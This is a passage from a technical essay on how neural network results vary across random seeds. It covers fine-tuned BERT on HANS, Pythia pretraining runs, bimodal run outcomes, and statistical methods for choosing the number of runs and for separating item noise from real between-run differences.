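McCoy and colleagues then used a second test, HANS, built to expose shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that follows this overlap rule will answer that it does. Pairs for which the overlap rule is wrong are diagnostic items. The table gives the share of correct answers on five kinds of diagnostic item.

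| Kind of pair | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| With a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| With a relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 points |
| With two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |

Since HANS has only two answers, the preference score for the overlap rule on the swapped pairs is 100% minus the accuracy. Across runs, the score ranged from 34% to 100%, with a mean of 81%. A researcher who trained only one model could have reported that BERT always follows the overlap rule on these sentences, or that it usually doesn't.

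The last row matters for planning because it shows that variation between runs depends on the kind of item as well as the training procedure. On passive sentences, nearly all of the same 100 networks followed the overlap rule nearly every time. An experimenter therefore can't estimate this variation from a different test, especially a standard one.

All 100 networks began with the same pretrained BERT. The experiment shows how much the results of fine-tuning that BERT can vary, but a different pretraining seed might have produced one whose fine-tuned copies nearly all rejected the swapped sentences, or nearly all accepted them. McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating the pretraining would increase the variation. Their results can't support a claim about how BERT's architecture or its pretraining generalises, because they have a sample of one for each.

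### Repeating the pretraining

Pretraining a language model repeatedly is expensive, so most collections of such runs are small. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest. It has ten pretraining runs of Pythia, a family of openly documented language models, at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, with 154 saved checkpoints per run. The seeds change the initial weights and the data order together. They also change how the software packs documents into training sequences, so no two runs see quite the same sequences.

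Training was largely stable. At each size, the ten runs reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests and passed through similar stages at similar times, except for two runs at the largest size, whose training loss spiked suddenly and whose scores dropped. Those runs' weight statistics had begun to look unusual long before that, but van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably. Stopping the bad runs early therefore could not have saved much compute.

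Runs with similar scores could still answer individual questions differently. On two sets of science questions, agreement between runs was only about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The stability that van der Wal and colleagues describe is therefore mostly in the average scores.

A much larger experiment with small models shows how much pretraining runs can differ on something the pretraining loss doesn't measure. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 transformers that differed only in initial weights and data order. The pretraining text stated facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, and identified each city only by a code. They then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning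 example, all four cities came from the Americas or all four came from the rest of the world. They tested the models on examples that mixed the two groups, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle.

The final pretraining losses fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%. Low pretraining loss poorly predicted which models would reach it, since the 27 models with the lowest losses included only two of the 15.

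Yang and Park also compared the two kinds of seed. They fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each, with different data orders. Models that had done well or badly kept doing so, and only those near the borderline varied much. In another test, they combined the initial weights of ten runs with the data orders of those runs. A run's original score didn't predict how well its initial weights would do with other data orders, or its data order with other initial weights. On this task, at least, no set of initial weights was consistently better across data orders, which is a good reason to vary both.

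In the BERT experiment, fine-tuning alone produced enormous variation, whereas the fine-tuning seed hardly affected most of the city models. The released BERT may be a borderline case for swapped sentences, like the few city models that the seed did affect. Testing this would require fine-tuning several separately pretrained BERTs, such as the 25 from Sellam and colleagues. The experiments also measured different things, since the city task tests an ability and has no second rule that the networks might prefer.

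When both seeds matter, the number of pretrained networks limits what the experiment can show. Suppose an experimenter pretrains P networks and fine-tunes each one F times. Let σ_P be the standard deviation between pretrained networks, once fine-tuning noise has averaged out, and σ_F the standard deviation between fine-tunings of one network. The standard error of the mean score, which is its typical distance from the true average for the procedure, is

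standard error = √(σ_P² / P + σ_F² / (P × F))

The table applies this to an imaginary case in which σ_P is 10 points, σ_F is 5 points, and the experimenter can run at most 20 fine-tunings.

| Pretrained networks | Fine-tunings of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10.1 points |
| 5 | 4 | 4.6 points |
| 20 | 1 | 2.5 points |

The first row is especially misleading because the problem isn't visible in the data. The 20 scores would vary by about 5 points, so an experimenter who treated them as independent runs would calculate a standard error of 1.1 points, about a ninth of the true one.

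### Runs that fall into two groups

Scores from repeated runs do not always cluster around an average. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues trained image networks to tell whether two objects in a picture were the same or different. They trained the networks on one kind of object, such as squiggles, and tested them on three other kinds, such as photographed objects. They chose the best settings by accuracy on the kind of object used in training, then trained each configuration with five seeds and reported the median.

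The best result came from a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP, a method that teaches a network to match pictures with captions. After fine-tuning on squiggles, its median accuracy was between 96.7% and 99.1% on the three unfamiliar kinds of object, but one of the five runs did much worse on all three. A ResNet-50, also pretrained with CLIP and fine-tuned on handwritten characters, had medians between 82.1% and 92.8%, and two of its five runs were much lower. The runs of each model differed only in how the training examples were divided into batches, which apparently determined whether the network learned a rule that worked for new objects.

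A median doesn't show a minority like this. Suppose 40% of all possible ResNet runs belong to the low group. The median of five runs would then fall in the high group 68% of the time and in the low group 32%, so two laboratories that repeated the experiment could easily report opposite conclusions. Tartaglini and colleagues guard against this by plotting all five runs in an appendix. But five runs are too few to estimate the size of a group. One low run out of five is compatible with a true share from 0.5% to 72%, and two out of five with 5% to 85%. The study therefore gives no reason to think the ResNet is less dependable than the transformer.

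Larger samples show the groups more clearly. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, which trained 80 transformers per configuration on English questions, compares networks of different depths. In one data mixture, 90% of the sentences that favoured either rule favoured the hierarchical one. The three-layer networks formed a single cluster, giving the hierarchical answer on about 70% of the diagnostic items, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks gave it on 100% of the items, while some gave it on none. Nearly every six-layer network had a definite rule, which depended on the seed. If seven six-layer runs in ten were at 100% and the rest at zero, their mean would also be 70%, the same as for the three-layer networks.

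Two groups can also appear because the score is too coarse, for instance if it gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. The researchers checked for this by measuring the probability the networks assigned to the right answers, and still found separate groups. But the distribution of training loss across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak, so someone who monitored only the training would not have known that the runs had divided.

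The same paper also repeats training with a larger model, in a way that takes less compute. The researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times. When the questions made up 10% of the data, one group of runs scored near zero because the networks did not produce valid answers, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. All 80 runs shared almost all their pretrained weights, so they are a sample of ways to retrain this model and show little about what would happen if someone pretrained it again.

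Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, compared separate pretraining runs, using ten seeds of Pythia at each of the same five sizes. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence by repeating what had followed the same symbol earlier. Some of the smaller models never learned this, while others of the same size did. At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten did. The researchers tested each model on a single prompt, so the result for any one model is fragile, although they report that tests with several prompts support the general finding. Pythia runs of one size had seemed much alike in average accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but some of them differed on this ability.

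### Choosing the number of runs

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of all possible runs, the probability of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in 10% of runs, there is only a 41% chance that at least one of five runs will show it, because the chance that it is absent from all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

If the behaviour appears in none of n training runs, its true rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound on that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the rate at which there is a 5% chance that no run would show the behaviour. For ten or more runs, 3/n is a good approximation.

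| Runs | Chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs | In 10% of runs | In 25% of runs | Highest plausible rate if it never appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 76% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 94% | 26% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% | 99.7% | 14% |
| 29 | 77% | 95% | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 59 | 95% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 3% |

Ten runs are therefore enough to find a common alternative behaviour but too few to rule out an uncommon one. All ten of the 160-million-weight Pythia models learned to repeat, but up to 26% of such models might still fail. Of the 278 runs of the city models, 15 (5.4%) reached 30% accuracy. Someone who had pretrained only ten would have had a 43% chance of getting at least one of these, and so would probably have concluded that this kind of model can't do the task. McCoy and colleagues describe work by Liška and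 colleagues, who trained 5,000 recurrent networks on a task that required combining learned steps and found that only a small number succeeded.

Seeing a behaviour once shows that it can happen but gives little information about how often. Seeing it in one run out of ten is compatible with a true rate between 0.3% and 45%. It may also be hard to tell whether a single unusual run belongs to a second group of runs or went wrong. An experimenter needs 22 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least two members of a group that makes up 20% of runs.

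The precision of an estimated average depends on its standard error, which is the standard deviation between runs divided by the square root of the number of runs. For the swapped sentences in the BERT experiment, where the standard deviation was 17 points, the 95% margin of error would have been about ±21 points with five runs, ±12 with ten, ±7 with 25 and ±3 with 100. These figures are rough because the scores were bunched near zero. For the passive sentences, where the standard deviation was 1 point, the margin would have been about ±1 with five runs. It is therefore better to start with a small pilot, measure the variation on the actual diagnostic items, and choose the number of runs from that. Part of the variation will be item noise, which more test items can reduce without more training.

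Researchers can often train a large model only a few times. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares ways of preparing a language model with three billion weights before its main training, using three seeds for each. The seeds change both the initial weights and the data order, and the paper reports the difference between methods separately for each seed. In every category of task, the difference had the same sign for all three seeds. This is some evidence of a consistent effect, but if there were no effect, the three differences would still agree in sign a quarter of the time in any given category. There is also only a 27% chance that a behaviour that occurs in one run in ten will appear in any of three runs. Three runs can therefore support a claim about an average difference that is much larger than the variation between seeds, but almost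 no claim about what every run will do.

### Plotting every run

With 5 to 100 runs per architecture, a plot can show each run as a dot positioned by its preference score. Unlike a mean and standard deviation, the plot shows whether the runs form one cluster or two. A 70% average calls for a different conclusion if every run scores near 70% than if some runs score 0% and the rest score 100%.

Rules for spotting outliers can also miss a second group of runs. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for runs more than two standard deviations from the mean of their ten. That works for one stray run, but not when two runs share a low score and the other eight share a high one. The two low runs lower the mean and inflate the standard deviation, so they are never more than two standard deviations below the mean, however large the gap. The rule did flag two runs at the largest Pythia size, which is possible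 when their scores differ from each other or when they stand out on different tests.

A formal test can supplement the plot. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* uses Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the observed scores are from the closest distribution with a single peak. With 80 runs, the test gave significant evidence of more than one peak for both the English questions and the multiple-choice questions. With five or ten runs, the test would often miss a real division, so a nonsignificant result is not a good reason to ignore two clear clusters in the plot.

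When the runs split into groups, reporting the share of runs in each group and the typical score within each is more informative than reporting an overall mean, because two architectures may differ in how often a run adopts the hierarchical rule, how consistently such a run applies it, or both.

### Fixing the checkpoint in advance

Each training step produces a new network, so the experimenter has to decide which one counts as the run's result. That choice can change the finding, as it would for the runs on English questions that swung between rules throughout training. It also affects how similar the runs appear. In the Pythia models, agreement beyond chance peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and fell to 0.5 by step 10,000. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak arose because the models all began by giving the same wrong answers.

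Training runs also differ in when they learn an ability. Baherwani and colleagues found that models of the same size learned to repeat at different steps depending on the seed, and that larger models learned earlier on average. If an experimenter compares two architectures at one early step, some runs will lack the ability only because they learn it later.

The riskiest way to choose a checkpoint is to take each run's best one on the diagnostic items. A network that guesses on 100 two-choice items scores 50% on average, but the best of ten independent attempts averages about 58%. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it grows with the number of checkpoints and favours the architecture whose accuracy varies more between them. Yang and Park scored each model by its highest accuracy on mixed questions during fine-tuning. They treated anything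 below 20.5% as a null result, which offers some protection, and the gap between 7% and 50% is much too large to come from this inflation alone. Still, each model's final accuracy may have been lower than its reported score.

A safer rule uses only the training schedule or ordinary held-out examples. It could choose the last step or the checkpoint with the lowest error on those examples. If the question is when a behaviour appears, the rule also has to specify what counts as appearing. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) requires an accuracy of at least 50% at three consecutive checkpoints, so that one lucky measurement doesn't count. The paper also reports results for thresholds from 30% to 70% and for longer periods. Under its main rule, the step at which a model acquired a hard task typically differed by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds.

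The experimenter should decide at the same time which runs to exclude. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight language models that differed only in initial weights and data order. Five reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) between 19.0 and 19.7, and three failed to converge, with values of 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The researchers excluded these three for that reason before measuring what they wanted to study, how easily a person could read the models' inner workings. They still listed all eight, because broken models can look deceptively readable. An experimenter who had measured readability first might have been tempted to keep the three failed runs.

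## Telling real differences between runs from noise in the test

Preference scores from several runs nearly always differ. Part of this spread may be between-run variance, which comes from runs favouring different rules and would remain even if the test had unlimited items. The rest is item noise. The training procedure doesn't consistently produce the same answer on some items, so each run's answers to them depend on chance, and these chance differences don't fully average out in a finite test. Only between-run variance shows that the seed changes a network's overall preference, and a small test can produce a wide spread without it.

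### Fifteen copies of Inception

Ritter and colleagues made an early and influential claim that changing the random seed changes a network's preferences. They trained Inception, a convolutional network, on ImageNet 15 times with different seeds, and tested each copy on triples of pictures. In one triple, the probe was a silver tuning fork, the shape match was a black tuning fork, and the colour match was a silver guitar capo. As in the later tests by Tartaglini and colleagues, the network chose the match whose features were more similar to the probe's. Its score was the share of triples in which it chose the shape match.

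The test used two sets of triples. The first came from a developmental psychology laboratory and had 50 triples, with 10 groups of objects each shown on 5 backgrounds. The second had 30 triples of everyday objects on white backgrounds, collected from the web.

| | Laboratory set (50 triples) | Web set (30 triples) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score at the start of training | 44.8% | 59.3% |
| Standard deviation at the start | 8.4 points | 7.3 points |
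| Mean score at the end | 62.8% | 95.8% |
| Standard deviation at the end | 4.9 points | 3.7 points |
| Correlation between score and accuracy | 0.15 | −0.06 |

All 15 copies had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet. The preference for shape appeared early in training, long before accuracy levelled off. A single copy's score could drift by up to three standard deviations during training.

It also tested 45 matching networks, which learn to label a new picture by comparing it with a few labelled examples. Each received its input from one of the Inception networks, whose weights stayed fixed. Each matching network's score was close to that of its Inception network and did not change during training. A system built from an existing network can therefore inherit that network's biases without the engineer noticing.

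This inheritance doesn't establish that each Inception network's score is a stable trait, because a finished network always gives the same answer to the same picture, and a matching network works from the same features of the same pictures. Item noise arises when a run's answers become fixed, so testing the run again on the same items can't reveal it. Detecting it requires different items or a calculation from the answers of many runs.

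### How much spread the test can produce

Let pᵢ be the share of all possible runs that give the shape answer on item i. If a run's answer on one item is unrelated to its answers on the others, the variance of the score over a test of n items is

item noise variance = (1/n²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

An item on which every run agrees adds nothing to this sum, and an item that splits the runs evenly adds the most. For a given average score p, the noise is therefore greatest when every item splits the runs in the same proportion. Its standard deviation is then

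ceiling = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 50 items and an average score of 62%, the standard deviation of a run's score due to chance is at most 6.9 points. Two runs with the same overall preference for shape could easily score 55% and 69%.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, tested how well the independence assumption holds for real networks. He trained a small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 for each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test images, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

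Errors on different test pictures were very close to independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one picture correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the networks should get both right, and 21.83% did. Of nearly 50 million pairs of test pictures, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points. Independent errors alone would give a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.145 percentage points across networks, close to the 0.149 observed.

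Jordan also proved that the variance observed on a finite test overestimates, on average, the variance that an unlimited supply of items would show. Subtracting the item noise corrects this:

between-run variance = n/(n − 1) × (observed variance − item noise variance)

For the CIFAR-10 networks, this leaves a standard deviation of about 0.033 points. The seed that scores best on this test is therefore hardly any better than the others at classifying new pictures of the same kind.

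Correcting for test noise can reveal changes that barely show in the raw spread. When Jordan doubled the learning rate from its best value, the observed standard deviation rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated between-run variance increased fivefold.

An experimenter can calculate item noise from how often runs disagree. Suppose a test has n items with two possible answers each, and a run gets item i right with probability pᵢ. Two runs then disagree on that item with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and if d is the average disagreement between pairs of runs, the standard deviation of accuracy due to item noise is √(d/(2n)). With more than two answers, this formula gives an upper limit, because two runs can disagree and both be wrong. For the CIFAR-10 networks of Summers and Dinneen, which disagreed on about 10.7% of 10,000 images, the limit is 0.23 percentage points. Most of the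 variation in accuracy they observed, including that from changing one bit, could therefore be item noise.

Jordan gives another shortcut for tasks with two answers: divide the average error rate by 2n to get the expected variance. This works when the runs are calibrated as a group, meaning that of the pictures that 30% of runs call a cat, about 30% are cats. Diagnostic items often break this condition. In the BERT experiment, the right answer to a swapped sentence was always "no", but on average 81% of runs said "yes". For such items, it is safer to estimate the variance from the disagreement between runs.

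### Where runs really differ

Runs on CIFAR-10 show almost no real differences only when training has converged and the test data resembles the training data. Jordan's other experiments break one or the other of these conditions. The table gives standard deviations of accuracy in percentage points. In the MRPC task, a language model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Training procedure and test | Observed | Estimated between-run |
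|---|---|---|
| ResNet on CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| ResNet on CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Larger ResNet on ImageNet | 0.118 | 0.034 |
| Smaller BERT, fine-tuned for MRPC | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Larger BERT, fine-tuned for MRPC | 2.24 | 2.08 |

After only four passes through the data, nearly all of the variation comes from real differences between runs. The larger BERT model has less than three times the observed standard deviation of the smaller one, but about ten times the between-run standard deviation after removing test noise. Earlier researchers also noticed that fine-tuning the larger model is unstable.

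The dependence of between-run variation on the test data matters more for measuring preferences. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and tested them on five collections of pictures. The estimated standard deviation in accuracy between runs was 0.034 percentage points on the ordinary test set and 0.071 on ImageNet-V2, a newer set meant to resemble it. On three collections chosen to be unlike the training photographs, it was 0.179, 0.181 and 0.257 points, with the largest figure for ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings. With that much variation, most groups of 50 runs would contain two networks whose true accuracy on drawings differs by more than a point.

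He does not claim to know why this happens. One explanation he cites comes from an analysis of a much simpler model, whose answers depended more on the starting weights when inputs fell outside the range of the training data.

Diagnostic items usually fall outside that range by design. For example, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 sentence pairs in the BERT networks' training data that supported the overlap rule and only 261 that contradicted it. About half of the contradicting pairs had a negation in the first sentence but not the second, so a network could keep the overlap rule and handle them with a separate rule about negation. A test made entirely of contradicting cases is therefore a likely place to find real differences between runs.

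Real differences between runs on one kind of unfamiliar item may not carry over to another. Runs that did better on ImageNet-Sketch also tended to do better on ImageNet-R, which includes many sketch-like pictures, but the relationship was modest (R² = 0.14). For every other pair of collections, R² was below 0.01. An estimate of between-run variance therefore applies to items like those in the test, and a seed that produces a strong shape preference on photographs may not do so on drawings.

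### The 2017 figures again

Ritter and colleagues' shape scores come from only 50 and 30 triples, so the scores' item noise could be large. The following calculation, which is in neither their paper nor Jordan's, uses only the published means, standard deviations and numbers of triples.

| | Laboratory set | Web set |
|---|---|---|
| Observed standard deviation | 4.9 points | 3.7 points |
| Ceiling for independent item noise | 6.8 points | 3.7 points |

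Independent flips on single triples could have produced all the spread in both sets, so the published summaries can't show that the seeds differed in their overall preference for shape.

They also can't show that the seeds were alike. The ceiling assumes that every triple divides the runs in the same proportion, which is unlikely. On some triples, every run probably gives the shape answer, and these triples add no noise. The table below shows three imaginary tests of 50 items, all with an average score of 62%, and what each would imply if the observed standard deviation were 4.9 points.

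| How the items divide the runs | Item noise | Between-run standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 get the shape answer from 62% of runs | 6.9 points | None detectable |
| 21 always get it, 9 never do, 20 split the runs evenly | 4.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 27 always get it, 15 never do, 8 split the runs evenly | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |

Jordan reports that the ceiling overstated the variance on CIFAR-10 by a factor of about 2.5. If the same factor applied to the 2017 triples, item noise would be 4.3 points on the laboratory set and 2.3 on the web set, leaving real standard deviations of about 2.3 and 2.9 points. The factor need not be the same, because it depends on how many items have a settled answer. The 15 networks' answers to each triple would be enough to calculate the actual noise without training more networks.

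Even then, 15 runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. For the laboratory set, an observed standard deviation of 4.9 points is compatible with a true value between about 3.6 and 7.7. At the start of training, the spread on the same set was 8.4 points, above its ceiling of 7.0, but 15 runs that differed only through independent item noise would exceed the ceiling by at least that much about one time in seven.

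### Fifty triples but ten groups of objects

The calculation so far treats the 50 laboratory triples as independent items, although each group of objects appears five times. A network that matches one group by shape on a plain background will often do the same on the other backgrounds. If it always did, the test would have only 10 independent items, and the ceiling would rise from 6.8 to 15.3 points. A different answer on a single group would then move a run's score by 10 points, twice the observed standard deviation.

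The right number of items depends on the claim. The triple is a sensible unit for a claim about these objects on various backgrounds. A claim that some seeds produce a stronger preference for shape in general has to hold for new objects, so the group is the better unit. Jordan's correction works with either unit, because his proofs do not require yes-or-no answers. To use it with groups, the experimenter averages each group's five answers, treats the averages as 10 item scores, and subtracts the noise in those scores. Applying the correction to the 50 triples instead would count a peculiarity of one group, repeated on five backgrounds, as a difference in overall preference.

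The drift during training is ambiguous in the same way. If the standard deviation is the spread between seeds at the end of training, a drift of three standard deviations is about 15 points, or seven or eight of the 50 triples. A network could drift that far by changing its answers for two groups of objects. Readers can't tell this from a general shift towards colour by looking at a curve of the score over time, but they could by looking at the answers to individual triples.

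### A correlation over 15 runs

Ritter and colleagues use the correlations of 0.15 and −0.06 to argue that differences in accuracy do not explain differences in preference. With 15 runs, an observed correlation of 0.15 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.39 to 0.62, so they could have missed a fairly strong relationship.

Noise also weakens any correlation between two scores. If the accuracy of Inception varies between seeds roughly as in Jordan's ImageNet experiment, the real standard deviation is 0.034 points, compared with an observed 0.118. Even a perfect correlation between real accuracy and shape preference would then appear as at most 0.29, and noise in the shape score would lower it further. A study with 15 runs would detect a correlation of that size less than one time in five. The observation that copies with near-equal accuracy had different shape scores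 is still valid, but the weak correlations add little to it.

### The swapped sentences

The BERT runs on swapped sentences are a much clearer case because the test was far larger. HANS has 1,000 examples of each sentence template, including the subject-object swap. With 1,000 items and a mean accuracy of 19%, item noise would produce a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points, but McCoy and colleagues observed 17. If the 100 runs had differed only by item noise, nearly all of them would have scored between 16% and 22%, but their scores ran from 0% to 66%.

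These items are also clustered, since they share a template and a small vocabulary. But to explain the result, the clustering would have to be so strong that the 1,000 sentences behaved like about five independent items. In a sense they did, because a run that rejects one swapped sentence tends to reject others, and this shared tendency is the preference the test is meant to measure. Because the sentences share a template, the claim applies only to this kind of sentence.

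A large test can also detect differences that are too small to matter. On the passive sentences, the standard deviation was about 1 point, still above the ceiling of roughly 0.3. The runs probably differ a little on passives, but nearly all of them follow the overlap rule there, so for most purposes they have the same preference.

On the standard test, by contrast, item noise could explain most of the variation among the same 100 networks. Two of them disagreed on 6.9% of the 9,815 questions, so item noise could be as large as 0.19 points. Noise of that size would produce a gap of about 0.9 points between the best and worst of 100 runs, and the actual gap was 1.2.

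### Splitting the test in half

An experimenter can check for real differences between runs without a formula for item noise by splitting the items into two halves, scoring every run on each half, and correlating the two sets of scores. If some runs really have a stronger preference, the runs that score high on one half should also score high on the other. Independent item noise does not produce this correlation.

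Jordan compared runs' scores on two halves of the CIFAR-10 test set. After four passes through the training data, runs that did well on one half tended to do well on the other. After 64 passes, this relationship had almost vanished. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, where the best run from the first half was no better than average.

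The size of the correlation depends on both kinds of variance. If B is the between-run variance and N is the item noise variance of the full test, the expected correlation between halves is

r = B / (B + 2N)

The factor of two is there because each half has only half the items and so twice the noise variance. The table applies this formula to the figures above.

| Runs and test | Expected correlation between halves |
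|---|---|
| ResNet on CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.03 |
| ResNet on ImageNet | 0.04 |
| Smaller BERT on MRPC | 0.04 |
| Larger BERT on MRPC | 0.76 |
| BERT on swapped sentences | 0.99 |

The correlation between two halves of a test understates the reliability of the full test, which has twice as many items as each half. If the halves have a correlation of r, the expected correlation between the full test and a second test of the same length is 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of 0.50 between halves corresponds to 0.67 for the full test.

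When the items are split into halves, related items should go in the same half. If the same tuning fork appears in both halves on different backgrounds, a run's quirk about tuning forks will raise the correlation and look like a general preference. The halves should also contain similar mixtures of items. A single split may give a high correlation by chance, so it is better to repeat the procedure with many random splits and average the correlations.

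The number of runs limits this check as much as the number of items does. With 15 runs, a correlation has to reach about 0.51 to differ significantly from zero, and with 100 runs about 0.20. The check could be applied to the 2017 study, because each of its 15 networks has a score on both sets of triples, but the paper does not report that correlation. If the real differences between runs had standard deviations of 2.3 and 2.9 points on the two sets, and both sets measured exactly the same preference, the expected correlation would be about 0.37. A test with 15 runs would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

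A shuffling test makes fuller use of the data. For each item, the experimenter randomly reassigns the answers among the runs. This preserves the number of runs giving each answer but removes any connection between a run's answers on different items. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much the runs' scores would vary from item noise alone. If the actual spread is wider than in 95% of the shuffles, that is good evidence that the runs really differ. If the items are clustered, a run's answers to a whole cluster should be reassigned together.

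### Certified robustness on two datasets

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* applies the split-half check to a different kind of score. A network's answer to a picture is certified if a verification program can prove within five minutes that no pixel change smaller than a chosen size would alter the answer. The researchers trained 10 small ResNets on MNIST and 10 to detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. They tried to certify each network's answers on 100 pictures, then correlated the number certified among the first 50 with the number certified among the last 50 across networks.

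The table shows results for some of the sizes of change tested in the paper. The ceilings are calculated from the means and are not in the paper.

| Dataset and size of change | Mean certified | Standard deviation | Ceiling for item noise | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 5.0 points | 98.6% |
| Mars, 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 4.2 points | 83.4% |
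| Mars, 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 4.9 points | 31.1% |
| Mars, 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 4.9 points | 73.3% |

On MNIST, the seeds clearly produce networks with different robustness. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, partly because the researchers stopped each run when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. As with the swapped sentences, the runs match on the standard measure but differ greatly on another.

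The Mars results are less clear. The paper takes the low correlations to mean that a seed with high robustness on one test may not keep its advantage on another, which is a fair warning to anyone choosing a network by its score. It also suggests that more test data would probably not help because the variance is too large to come from the choice of test pictures. That argument is convincing for MNIST, but for the Mars networks at the size of change with the lowest correlation, item noise could account for up to two-thirds of the variance, and more pictures would reduce that noise.

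The 31.1% figure is also very uncertain. With 10 networks, it is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.40 to 0.79, and it is the lowest of six correlations calculated from the same networks. The differences between the Mars correlations may therefore mean little.

### Choosing a seed, and reducing the noise

Ritter and colleagues suggest that an engineer who wants a particular preference could train several seeds and keep the most suitable network. This works only to the extent that the differences between networks are real. Suppose the observed standard deviation on the laboratory set is 4.9 points, and the standard deviation of the real differences is 2.3. About 22% of the variance is then real, so a network that scores 8 points above average on these triples would be expected to score a little under 2 points above average on new ones. For the larger BERT on MRPC, where most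 of the variance is real, keeping the best of several runs would give a real improvement. In either case, the engineer should test the chosen network again on items not used to choose it.

The most direct way to reduce item noise is to add items. For real variance to make up 80% of the observed variance, a test like the laboratory set would need about 1,000 independent triples if the real standard deviation is 3 points, or about 370 if it is 5 points. These are upper estimates because they use the ceiling. The added triples would need to include new objects, not just more backgrounds for the same ten groups of objects.

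Another option is to record more than the final answer. Weak and strong preferences for the shape match both count as shape answers, but a tiny difference can reverse a weak one. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) compares runs by the distribution of their raw outputs, because accuracy can hide differences in what the networks compute. For the shape test, this would mean recording how much closer the probe's features are to one match than to the other. Small changes would then have small effects on the score, although the score would measure the strength of the network's evidence as well as its choices.

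Real differences between runs need to be separated from item noise when the claim is that the runs themselves differ, or that one architecture's runs vary more than another's. For example, an architecture with more items near an even split will have a wider spread of scores on a small test even if its runs are no more varied in their overall preference. The separation isn't needed to test whether two architectures have different average scores on a fixed set of items, because the spread of the run scores already includes the item noise, and the standard error calculated from it is correct.

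## Testing whether two architectures differ or agree

With several runs of each architecture, an experimenter can test whether the architectures' average preferences differ or are practically the same. These claims need different tests, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that the architectures agree. Both tests depend on what the experimenter counts as one observation.

### Runs as observations

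Suppose an experimenter trains one transformer and one convolutional network and tests both on 10,000 diagnostic items. The transformer chooses shape on 70% of them and the convolutional network on 68%. A test that counts each item as an observation gives p ≈ 0.002, which is good evidence that these two networks differ. It is not evidence that the architectures differ, because another transformer trained the same way might have scored 66%.

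Even two runs of the same procedure can differ significantly on such a test. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) studies language models in which a router sends each word to a few of many sub-networks. Two runs of one configuration with different seeds differed in prediction error by 0.013, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.021. Sellam and colleagues scored two of their BERTs for gender bias and got averages of 0.37 and 0.57 (p = 0.009), although the two models differed only in their pretraining seed.

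In simulations from *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, 95% intervals based only on resampled items contained the true difference only about 53% of the time when runs varied a lot. Adding runs did not help, because the intervals still left out the variation between runs.

For a claim about a training procedure, each training run counts as one observation, no matter how many test items are used to evaluate the model. Reveron-Fonseca applied this rule when comparing two kinds of agent, counting each training seed once and not treating the test maps as extra observations.

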